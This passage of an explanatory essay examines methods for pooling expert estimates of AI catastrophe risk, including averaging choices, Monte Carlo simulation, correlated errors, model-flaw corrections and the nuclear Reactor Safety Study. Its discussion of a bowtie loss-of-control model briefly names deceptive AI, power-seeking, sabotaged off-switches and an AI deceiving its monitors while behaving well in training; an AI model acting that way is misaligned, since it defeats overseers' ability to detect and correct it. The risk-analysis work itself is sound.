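The plain mean is right here because exactly one of the two accounts is true and the player knows how likely each is. A modeller is in a similar position when her experts disagree because they hold different theories of how AI will develop. When they share a theory and differ through small errors of judgement, the geometric mean may well be more accurate. The disagreements about AI risk that survive months of discussion look more like differences in theory, so the plain mean is usually the better choice for decisions about AI risk, provided the modeller is willing to give each side's theory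 the weight that the mean gives it.

### Pooling before or after multiplying

Another reader of Froolow's essay invented two experts, Aida and Bjorn, whom the modeller trusts equally. Each estimates the probability of six steps. Aida gives 10% for every step and Bjorn gives 99%. Multiplying the six estimates gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply each expert's steps, then take the mean of the two totals | 47% |
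| Take the geometric mean of odds at each step, then multiply | 21% |
| Take the mean at each step, then multiply | 2.6% |
| Multiply each expert's steps, then take the geometric mean of odds of the totals | 0.4% |

The 47% is correct if either Aida or Bjorn is right about every step, whereas the 2.6% is correct if each of them is equally likely to be right at each step, independently of the other steps. In the second case, the risk reaches 94% only if Bjorn is right about all six steps, which has a 1 in 64 chance. Usually each of them is right about two, three or four steps, and the risk is tiny.

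An optimist about AI is usually optimistic at several steps for the same reason, so the coin tosses are unrealistic. If the first step happens, Bjorn becomes much more credible than Aida, and the modeller should raise the pooled probability for the second step from 54.5% to 91%. If the modeller keeps updating this way, as in the two-world example, the product of the pooled probabilities is 47%. Averaging the experts' totals gives the same answer without the updating.

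Froolow preferred 0.4% because averaging barely distinguishes Aida's one in a million from 1%, though the two differ by several orders of magnitude. The mean does lose that detail, but if Bjorn has an even chance of being right, the risk is at least 47% whether Aida's figure is one in a million or one in a billion. The 0.4% is a compromise between their opinions, and nobody should bet on it without a reason to think Bjorn is much less likely to be right.

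### Monte Carlo simulation

So far each expert has given only single numbers. To include their ranges as well, modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the multiplication thousands of times with different inputs:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each input, based on the experts' estimates and ranges.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Multiply the values and record the product.
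4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Sort the products and read off the mean, the median and the range.

To draw a value from an input's distribution, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and finds the value with that share of the probability below it. For an input spread evenly between 20% and 60%, a random number of 0.75 gives 50%. An 80% range for the result runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the products of the drawn values.

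A simulation adds a little random error of its own. If the products have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the mean of 5,000 draws is typically off by 15/√5,000, or about 0.2 points. More draws reduce this error but add no information about AI.

### Why the median falls and the mean does not

When the inputs are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. For two inputs X and Y, the mean of the product is the sum of every possible xy, weighted by its probability. Independence means that the probability of getting both x and y is P(x)P(y), so the sum separates into two parts:

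mean of XY = Σ Σ xy P(x)P(y) = [Σ x P(x)] × [Σ y P(y)].

The same argument works for six inputs. If a modeller widens her ranges without changing the mean of any input, the result will be more spread out, but its mean will not change.

The median usually falls. In this invented example, each of six independent inputs has two equally likely values that average 60%.

| Possible values of each input | Mean of the product | Median of the product | Lowest and highest product |
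|---|---|---|---|
| 60% only | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 50% or 70% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 1.6% to 11.8% |
| 30% or 90% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 0.07% to 53% |
| 20% or 100% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.006% to 100% |

When inputs are multiplied, a high input doesn't fully offset an equally distant low one. Changing one input from 60% to 30% halves the product, but changing another from 60% to 90% raises it only by half, so both changes together leave three-quarters of the original. Typical draws therefore fall as the inputs spread out, while a few draws in which nearly every input is high keep the mean up. In the last row, 89% of draws are below the mean.

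A person who is unsure about the risk should use the mean as her probability of catastrophe, for the same reason as the player with two coins. The median is only the value that half of the draws fall below. Both are worth reporting, but getting a lower number by switching from the mean to the median doesn't mean the risk is smaller.

The rule has two conditions. First, the inputs have to be independent. Otherwise the mean of XY is the product of the means of X and Y plus their covariance, which is positive if X and Y tend to be high or low together. If the six inputs in the third row were always either all 30% or all 90%, as in the two-world example, the mean would be 26.6%.

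The other condition is that widening a range must leave the input's mean unchanged. Widening it in log-odds changes the mean. An 80% estimate whose odds could be off by a factor of four has a range of 50% to 94%, and if those two values are equally likely, they average 72%. Doing this to six inputs of 80% lowers the mean of the product from 26% to 14%. The same widening raises the mean of small inputs, so a 10% estimate ends up with a mean of 17%. If the expert meant 80% as her overall probability for the step, the modeller should shift the widened distribution upwards until its mean is 80% again.

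### Froolow's survey

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its view of AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrives and said that lowering this estimate to 3% or less would be a major change. In it, Froolow argued that the risk was about 1.6% and that we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%.

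The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems likely to contain many civilisations although we see none. The usual calculation multiplies factors such as the share of planets on which life arises. Scientists' estimates of some factors differ by many orders of magnitude, so Sandberg and his co-authors drew a value for each factor at random from the published estimates, multiplied the values together, and repeated this thousands of times. The average number of civilisations could be large even though many of the combinations implied none. The blogger Scott Alexander compared this to a god who tosses a coin and creates either ten billion civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so finding none would not be surprising.

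*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* used answers from 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI had been invented and leaving out deliberate misuse. Froolow ran 5,000 simulations, drawing the answer for each step from a random respondent. A single simulation could combine one person's view of how hard safe AI is to build with another's view of whether humanity could contain a dangerous system.

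Froolow's essay and later replies to readers give enough figures to separate the effects of the different choices.

| Calculation from the same survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds at each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Plain mean at each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Simulation mixing respondents, plain mean of the products | 9.6% |
| Simulation mixing respondents, geometric mean of odds of the products | 1.6% |
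| Each respondent's answers kept together, plain mean of the products | 17.3% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together, geometric mean of odds of the products | 2.3% |

Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changing the type of average, although the essay presents it as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. The 18.7% figure uses the geometric mean of odds at each step, which can be well above the plain mean when most answers are close to 100%. (For answers of 99%, 99% and 50%, it is 96%, while the plain mean is 83%.) Using plain means gives 9.7%. The simulation's mean is 9.6%, as expected from the rule for independent inputs, so the 5,000 draws changed almost nothing. The remaining fall, to 1.6%, comes from summarising the same draws by their geometric mean of odds.

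If the simulated risks are accepted as they stand, the probability of catastrophe is their average, which must be higher than 1.6%. About 5% of the draws had a risk of 50% or more, and these alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. One reader gave the example of a god who tosses a coin to decide whether the risk is 3% or 33%, which makes the overall risk 18%. The comparison with the Fermi paradox fails here because that average is of a number of civilisations, and an average of five billion doesn't determine the chance that there are none.

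The gap between 9.6% and 17.3% comes instead from correlation within each respondent's answers. Some respondents gave high answers at most steps, so their totals were very high. Mixing their answers with other people's broke up these runs of high answers and removed much of the top of the distribution. The geometric mean changes much less because it depends on the average logarithm. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its inputs, so shuffling the answers should not change that average. The geometric mean still rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, partly because odds grow quickly at high probabilities and partly because some respondents had skipped questions.

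Mixing also gives very sceptical respondents more influence. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10%, and one of them gave four. When each person's answers stay together, that respondent supplies one of the 42 totals, or 2.4%. When the simulation mixes answers across respondents, at least one of those four low answers appears in about 9% of the chains. At a reader's suggestion, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, which raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. Froolow agreed that this was an important limitation.

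Froolow called the assumption of independence the essay's biggest weakness but thought the results would hold despite it. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would produce, mainly at the step about how hard AI is to align, and a version with only four steps gave a similar geometric mean. Froolow estimated that ignoring correlation might have cut the result by about half, which seemed tolerable when the uncertainty covered orders of magnitude. This is fair for the geometric mean, but accounting for correlation is enough to move the plain mean from well below the Future Fund's 15% to slightly above it.

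Froolow weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds as the average but cared more about the shape of the distribution. Froolow argued that funders should plan separately for a low-risk world and a high-risk one instead of preparing for a medium risk that may not exist.

This advice depends on whether the spread of answers describes different possible worlds. One reader imagined two respondents who would both answer 50%. The first believes survival is a matter of luck, with a 50% chance whatever anyone does. The second believes the problem is either easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk, but has no idea which. A survey made up entirely of either type would show no spread, even though research could resolve the second type's uncertainty but not the first's. The actual survey measured how much people disagree. Froolow's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world also requires assuming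 that each combination of their answers is a world we might be in.

### Drawing from one expert at a time

In Murray and colleagues' study of AI and cybercrime, each draw of the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and takes every factor in the model from that expert's distributions, so it doesn't mix different experts' estimates within a draw. The mean of the results is then the average of the experts' own means, which corresponds to the 47% in the example of Aida and Bjorn.

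The team turned each expert's best guess and range into a distribution. For probabilities they used beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1 and can lean in either direction. For quantities such as the number of attackers they used PERT distributions, which have a lowest value a, a highest value b and a most likely value m. The mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

The best guess is used as the most likely value because experts tend to report that rather than their mean. The difference can be large. In an invented example with a best guess of 200 criminal groups and limits of 100 and 400, the mean is 217. If the upper limit is 2,000, the mean is 483, more than twice the best guess. A modeller who multiplied the experts' best guesses would miss this difference, and the error would grow with every skewed factor.

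The results for ransomware attacks on small businesses were very lopsided. In the human experts' distribution for total risk, the mean was above the top of the interquartile range, so more than three-quarters of the draws were below the mean. A reader who saw only the middle half of the draws would have underestimated the expected damage.

Taking all the factors from one expert preserves the differences between optimists and pessimists, but it misses some of the reasons an expert could be wrong at several steps together. In SaferAI's model, only the AI's benchmark score links the factors within an expert's answers. An expert who overestimates how well AI works outside a test environment may give figures that are too high for the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage. The simulation would draw those errors separately, which makes the range for each expert too narrow. The team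 also says that damage per attack probably has a fatter tail than its method captures, and suggests modelling extreme losses separately.

### Finding the inputs that drive the spread

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its inputs, so if the inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up to the variance of the product's logarithm. To estimate how much each input contributes to the spread, a modeller can divide the top of its range by the bottom, take the logarithm of this ratio, square it and compare the squares across inputs. The table shows the results for Carlsmith's six steps, using invented 80% ranges.

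| Step | Invented 80% range | Top divided by bottom | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power-seeking systems become possible | 50% to 80% | 1.6 | 3% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 65% to 95% | 1.5 | 2% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 20% to 75% | 3.8 | 28% |
| 4. Some systems do over $1 trillion of damage | 45% to 85% | 1.9 | 6% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses control | 10% to 70% | 7.0 | 60% |
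| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 90% to 99% | 1.1 | 0.1% |

The fifth step accounts for most of the spread. If the inputs are independent and roughly lognormal (symmetric on a logarithmic scale), the 80% range for the product runs from about 0.8% to 10%, a factor of 12. Halving the width of the fifth range on the logarithmic scale would reduce this factor to 6. Halving the first range in the same way would leave it at about 12, so a better forecast of when powerful AI will arrive would hardly narrow the range for the product.

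This shortcut works only for a chain of multiplied steps. For other models, the modeller can fix one input at a time and see how much the distribution of results changes. Murray and colleagues applied such a measure, Borgonovo's delta, to the four factors multiplied in their cyberattack models, and found that all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty. Froolow instead compared draws with results below 3% to draws with results above 35%. Among the steps concerning AI that escapes control, the most informative was whether a dangerous system would go on to disempower humanity. The self-described experts' average was also furthest from the average for all respondents on this step (76% against 57%).

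An input can raise the estimated risk without adding uncertainty. If everyone agrees that AI will double the number of attacks, that input doubles the estimate but adds nothing to its spread. SaferAI used a separate method, Shapley values, to divide the increase in risk among the factors. In a multiplicative model, each factor's share is based on the logarithm of its own increase, so a factor that quadruples gets twice the share of one that doubles.

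### When the links between inputs are unknown

Two kinds of dependence can affect a chain. One is between the events, which correct conditional probabilities already include. If the modeller has only unconditional probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all n events happen still has limits:

p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all) ≤ the smallest p.

If the expression on the left is negative, the lower limit is zero. For six events with a 60% chance each, the limits are 0% and 60%, and multiplying gives 4.7%, which is almost a guess. For ten claims that are each 99% certain, the limits are 90% and 99%, and multiplying gives 90.4%. The second calculation matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Murray and colleagues point out that confidence in the main claim of such an argument requires extremely high confidence in every part, and that simple ways of combining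 the parts often assume independence without good reason.

The other kind of dependence is between the errors in the inputs, and conditional probabilities don't remove it. An expert may be too optimistic about the third step and the fifth for the same reason. To find out how much this could matter, the modeller can run the simulation twice, first drawing a separate random number for each input, then using the same random number for all of them so that every input is high or low together.

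For the invented ranges above, the independent run gives an 80% range of about 0.8% to 10%, and the fully linked run gives 0.3% to 34%. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of logarithms gives about 0.4% to 20%. The medians are similar, but the linked runs have higher means. If all these results would lead to the same decision, the modeller needn't worry about the links. If not, she can ask the experts: "If you learned that your answer for the third step was much too low, would you also raise your answer for the fifth?"

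Errors can also offset one another, though this is less common in practice. For Aida and Bjorn, the mean is lowest if each of them is always right about exactly three steps, which makes the risk 0.1% every time. If the modeller knows only the two experts' answers and gives each expert an even chance of being right at every step, she could defend any mean from 0.1% to 47%. She has to assume something about how the answers are linked, even if she assumes they are independent.

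### A narrow range for loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026 shows how much assuming independence can narrow a result. It uses the bowtie method to estimate the probability that humanity loses control of advanced AI by 2070. A bowtie diagram places the threats that could cause a central event on the left, the event's consequences on the right, and barriers that might stop them on both sides. The six threats include deceptive AI, power-seeking and sabotaged off-switches. Each has two or three barriers, such as monitoring or international rules.

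For each of six threats, the model multiplies the probability of the threat by the probabilities that its barriers fail, then adds the six results. For deceptive AI, the central values are 20% for the threat and 60%, 50% and 45% for the failure of three barriers, which gives 2.7%. Across 1,000 simulations, the median probability of losing control was 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

A range of three percentage points is very narrow for this subject. The authors took their inputs from the literature, often inferring a figure where a source gave none, and let each barrier's failure rate vary by only ten points either way. They then drew all the inputs independently, so high draws for one threat mostly cancelled low draws for another. Even the same type of barrier, such as "scalable alignment techniques", which appears under three of the threats, could be strong against one threat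 and weak against another in the same simulation.

The preprint's sensitivity test gives a reason to doubt the 90% range. Setting all six threat probabilities to their lowest values reduced the mean to 8.2%, and setting them to their highest values raised it to 17.9%. Both results are far outside the range. If all the inputs, including the barriers, move up and down together, the published figures imply a 90% range of about 6% to 23%. The actual dependence between inputs is probably somewhere between full independence and this extreme, but someone who has underestimated one danger from advanced AI has quite likely underestimated the others.

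The model also assumes that the barriers fail independently. But an AI system that can deceive the people monitoring it can probably also behave well during training designed to keep it correctable. If failures are correlated, the chance that all of a threat's barriers fail could be as high as the failure rate of the most reliable one. With the central values, this would raise the total from about 12% to 38%. The authors acknowledge that correlated failures could make their estimate too low, but they still describe the narrow range as a sign of robustness.

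Overlap between the threats would lower the total. The model adds their probabilities as if no two could happen together, but a deceptive AI might also seek power and disable its off-switch. If all six threats were aspects of the same failure, the total could be as low as 2.7%, the probability of the most likely path.

Overlap causes a more obvious error on the right side of the bowtie. The paper reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, interprets it as the average harm once control is lost, and concludes that barriers would prevent most of the damage. But its formula multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula adds six consequences that could all happen at once.

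## Allowing for errors in the model itself

A Monte Carlo simulation varies a model's inputs between draws but keeps its structure the same. If the bowtie model leaves out a seventh threat, that threat has a probability of zero in all 1,000 draws, and running more draws would not change this. The resulting range shows how uncertain the answer would be if the structure were right, so anyone who doubts the structure needs a wider range.

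### If the argument is flawed

When a safety report puts a risk at one in a billion, it gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drop this assumption by averaging over both possibilities:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound. In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and disaster then has a one in a thousand chance. The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

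The correction can be large for a model of AI risk too. Suppose a model estimates the risk at 0.1% but has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk is 5% if it is flawed. The total risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. Most of this comes from the second term, so the total would be 0.5% even if the model's estimate were zero.

The same formula lowers high estimates. If a model gives a risk of 50%, but there is a 30% chance that the model is flawed and the risk in that case is again 5%, the total is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% = 36.5%. The table uses invented values to show how the total depends on the two added inputs, the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one.

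| Model's result | 10% chance of a flaw, 5% risk if flawed | 30% chance of a flaw, 5% risk if flawed | 30% chance of a flaw, 20% risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 36.5% | 41% |

To judge how likely a flaw is, Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at the theory, the model built from it and the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using an inadequate theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory, but their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Calculation errors are common even in good journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained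 mistakes.

An argument with more steps is more likely to contain an error. One analysis used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a particle collider at Brookhaven destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is far larger than the risk itself. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

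Models of AI risk have no tested theory behind them, so a 30% chance of a serious flaw looks modest. "Flaw" should mean an error that the input ranges don't already cover, because otherwise the modeller counts the same error twice.

The risk if the model is flawed is harder to estimate, and people may say 5% simply because it sounds modest. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks 99% confidence would be arrogant, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A modeller should therefore ask what she would believe about AI risk if she learned that her model was worthless, and show the total risk for several answers.

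### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers multiplied probabilities in this way long before anyone did so for AI, and enough accidents have happened since to check their results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took three years and cost about $4 million. His team used event trees, which follow a fault forwards to its consequences, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes. They combined failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves with rates of human error.

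The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said its probabilities for nuclear accidents could be off by roughly a factor of five in either direction. In the summary, the team conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but called a significant omission unlikely.

After complaints from Congress, the commission asked a group of critics, defenders and newcomers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and inadequate treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety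 systems at once.

The reviewers found some errors that overstated the risk and others that understated it. Rasmussen's team had often chosen cautious values, and had not allowed for operators improvising during an accident, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant had done. But the reviewers did not accept that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. They considered the method sound, although no tree of possible accidents can be complete.

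They could not say by how much the bounds were too narrow. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13 and that the mean was probably 12 times too high. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, cites the milder view of the electricity industry's research institute that the bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much.

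In January 1979 the commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a policy statement. In it, the commission stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable but still allowed its staff to use the estimates, with care, to compare designs (Hendrie, 1979).

### Predicted and observed accidents

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The largest American reactors had by then run for little more than 300 reactor-years, so the study's central rate implied less than a 2% chance of a core melt among them. At five times that rate, the chance was about 8%. The accident suggested that the central rate was too low, though one accident is weak evidence about a rate.

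The study did better at ranking the dangers. The accident combined a small loss of coolant with operator mistakes, and the study had identified both as important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained a few months before the accident that the commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

Worldwide, there have been eight core-damage accidents in a little more than 15,000 reactor-years.

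| | Rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 15,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Study's central estimate | 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 |
| Five times that rate | 1 in 4,000 | 3.75 |
| Observed | about 1 in 1,900 | 8 |

If the central estimate were right for all these reactors and accidents were independent, the chance of eight or more accidents would be about one in a million. At five times the estimated rate, the chance would be about 4%.

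The comparison is not entirely fair, because Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, while the worldwide record includes other designs, and "core damage" is a looser term than "core melt". Accidents can also share a cause, as when an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011. But even half the recorded number of accidents would be about five times the central prediction, at the edge of the stated uncertainty. The study's range was too narrow for the world's reactors, and probably for American ones too.

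The commission kept using the method. Writing for it after Fukushima, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that such accidents raise questions about the need for risk models, but still call the models an important tool for making decisions.

### What carries over to AI

Common causes are also a problem in AI risk models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that most current models assume their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modelling every such link quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, because five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45.

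Reactor engineers could measure how often a valve fails and list most of the ways a reactor might go wrong, two advantages that AI forecasters lack. Jackson and colleagues argue that such lists work poorly for AI, because general-purpose systems operate in open-ended settings and can make errors that are hard to notice. Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, so even an accurate model can soon be out of date.

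*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats the contrast with engineering as a matter of degree. It points out that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on either, and that risk managers often have to work with disputed expert judgements. This is a good reason to estimate AI risk despite the lack of data, but not a reason to expect the estimate to be as accurate as one for reactors.

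The reactor study seems to have been too low by a factor of about ten, but that is not a reason to multiply Carlsmith's 5% by ten. When an estimate is as low as 1 in 20,000, most serious errors in the model will have made it too low. Estimates of AI catastrophe are often between 5% and 50%, where an error could easily have made them either too high or too low.

AI forecasters have no comparable record of accidents to test a whole model against, so the workshop's participants suggested testing parts of a model. For example, researchers can run a trial to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the estimate used in the model. They can also check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers, though a model can pass this test and still be wrong. For Carlsmith's chain, experiments might provide some evidence about how hard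 it is to build safe systems, but they can hardly test whether humanity would permanently lose control.

### Several models with different steps

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it can hold even when the first is wrong. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They added that any that did not evaporate would either be harmless or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

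As an invented example, if two models each have a 30% chance of a serious flaw and their flaws are independent, both are flawed only 9% of the time. If the second is flawed in 80% of the cases where the first is, both are flawed 24% of the time, and the second model adds little. Models of AI risk often draw on the same earlier models. Froolow, for instance, adapted the survey's steps from Carlsmith's, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either had the right structure.

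Workshop participants came close to agreeing that the field needs many models rather than one. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing and averaging them, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters can give more weight to models that predicted past weather well, while the weights for models of AI catastrophe would also have to come from judgement.

Averaging also requires models of the same event. The chains discussed so far give 2.6% for extinction from misaligned AI, 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 and 12.8% for loss of control by 2070, so their average would not be the probability of any single event. Before combining such chains, a modeller has to extend or shorten them until they end in the same outcome by the same date.

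Models that give very different totals can still be useful if they rank the options the same way. Two models' estimates of expected damage might differ by a factor of ten, but in both, stronger monitoring might prevent more damage than tighter access rules. That would help someone choosing between the two measures, but not a regulator who needs to know whether the risk is above 5%.

Using data instead of steps replaces one structural assumption with another. titotal takes a curve that researchers fitted to the death tolls of over 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to the death of the whole human population. The extended curve gives a three in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers seven more. If the curve bent slightly downwards, the answer could be a thousand times lower.

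The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) combined rival assumptions in a single model. Its network links disputed claims, such as whether AI will be safe by default, to the likelihood of various disasters. This helps show whether two people disagree about how the world works or only about a number. Before asking for probabilities, the team had people sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices, to find out whether they understood the terms differently.

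MTAIR's developers also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts, possible mistakes in the network and unknown unknowns. A user who distrusts long-term forecasting could then give less weight to the model's conclusions. Including these doubts is better than omitting them, but someone still has to choose a number for each, much as they do for the chance of a flaw in Ord and colleagues' formula.

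### Scenarios nobody listed

A modeller can add a category for routes to catastrophe that are missing from her list. If she thinks a share s of the total risk lies outside the model, the total is the model's result divided by (1 − s). For a model that gives 5%, the total is 6.7% if a quarter of the risk is missing, 10% if half is, and 20% if three-quarters is. The total is very sensitive to s when s is large, so a modeller who believes that most of the risk is missing would do better to improve the model than to rely on this correction.

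Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods give lower bounds on the risk, because they cover only some scenarios. A lower bound can show that a danger is worth working on, but not that a system is safe.

This holds only if the model's existing steps are right. A model can also leave out things that would prevent a catastrophe, like the improvising operators that Rasmussen's team ignored. For AI, these might include a public backlash after an early accident or an unexpected technical discovery. A category that can only add risk will bias the estimate upwards, so the modeller should also ask how much risk an unlisted safeguard might remove.

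### Comparison with a direct estimate

The gap between an expert's direct estimate of the whole risk and the product of her probabilities for the steps is also a rough measure of uncertainty about the model's structure. The 20% and 5% in the earlier example are 0.68 apart in base-10 log-odds, where one unit is a factor of ten in the odds.

Soares and Robins each got different answers from their own views when they changed the method. Soares' estimates of 77% from three premises and 69% from six differ by 0.18 in base-10 log odds, while Robins' 42% and his adjusted 17% differ by 0.54. The choice of method alone can therefore shift the odds by a factor of more than three, though two cases are too few to establish a typical shift.

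Close agreement between a chain and a direct estimate may be only weak evidence that either is right. titotal describes how a prominent thinker might casually say 5%, others then start from that number, and it becomes the moderate position. An expert who has heard 5% for years may give it as her direct estimate and then, without noticing, choose probabilities for the steps that multiply to it.

### Building a total range

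Once a modeller has measured each kind of doubt, she can combine them into one range. Suppose her median is 5% and her standard deviations, in base-10 log-odds, are 0.3 for each expert's own doubt about the inputs, 0.5 for differences between experts, and 0.4 for the structure of the model. These figures are illustrative, but the 0.5 is close to what a 2022 tournament suggests. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster there were 0.9 apart on this scale about extinction from AI. That gap alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.45 if both groups get equal weight.

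If the three sources are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is

√(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = √0.50 = 0.71.

For a normal distribution, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the median, or 1.16 units here. The odds could therefore be off by a factor of about 15 in either direction. A probability of 5% is −1.28 in these units, so the range runs from −2.44 to −0.12, or from about 0.4% to 43% as a probability.

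| Sources included | Standard deviation | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within experts | 0.30 | 1.7% to 14% | 6% |
| Within and between experts | 0.58 | 0.6% to 32% | 9% |
| Within and between experts, and structure | 0.71 | 0.4% to 43% | 11% |

The mean rises from row to row because the median stays at 5% while the upper end of the range rises much more than the lower end falls. Keeping the median at 5% is right only if the modeller thinks that errors in the structure are as likely to lower the odds by a given factor as to raise them. If 5% was already her overall probability, with all her doubts included, she should keep the mean at 5% instead. The median would then be just under 2%, and the range would be about 0.1% to 21%.

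The calculation also assumes that the three kinds of error are independent. They may well be correlated, since an optimistic modeller could both choose optimistic experts and build a chain that leaves out dangerous routes. With a correlation of 0.5 between the differences among experts and the errors in structure, the range widens to about 0.2% to 56%. If all three errors were perfectly correlated, their standard deviations would add up to 1.2, and the range would be 0.06% to 83%.

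Counting the same disagreement twice makes the range too wide. Experts often give different numbers because they have different models in mind. If the spread of 0.5 between experts already includes all the uncertainty about the model's structure, the extra 0.4 should not be added, and the correct range is the one in the middle row, 0.6% to 32%. A modeller also counts disagreement twice by widening each expert's range to cover disagreement with colleagues and then adding the spread between experts.

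To separate disagreement about inputs from disagreement about structure, an analyst can have all the experts estimate the same chain with the same definitions, so that the spread between them reflects only the inputs. She can then ask each expert to estimate the same event with a different chain, and use the change in each person's answer to measure the effect of structure. Experts who can't accept the first chain even as an assumption will still let their doubts about its structure affect their inputs, so she should ask for their reasons and leave objections to the structure out of the spread between experts.

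## Reporting the result to policymakers

After combining the experts' estimates and allowing for errors in the model, a modeller has a distribution of possible risks, but a minister or company board may read only one line about it. The table shows five ways to write that line for the invented estimate with a 90% range of 0.4% to 43%.

| Form | Example | What the reader can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
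| One number | 11% | Whether it rests on thousands of observations or on guesses |
| Range | 0.4% to 43% | Which values in the range are more likely |
| Full distribution | A 16% chance that the risk is below 1%, 52% that it is between 1% and 10%, and 32% that it is above 10% | Which assumptions produced the shape |
| Verbal rating | "Low" | How low |
| Probability with a confidence grade | 11%, low confidence | How far the 11% could be off |

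The mean of the distribution is 11% and the median is 5%. Readers who see only the range and assume that every value in it is equally likely will think the average risk is about 22%, twice the actual mean. Reporting only "11%" may lead readers to assume that somebody measured it. Extra digits make this worse, because people tend to take a figure like "12.4%" as a sign of expertise.

Some officials worry that admitting uncertainty makes people trust a figure less. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that adding a numerical range to a statistic reduced trust only slightly, while a verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. The statistics concerned subjects such as unemployment and migration, so the result may not hold for a range as wide as 0.4% to 43%.

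### The IPCC's two scales

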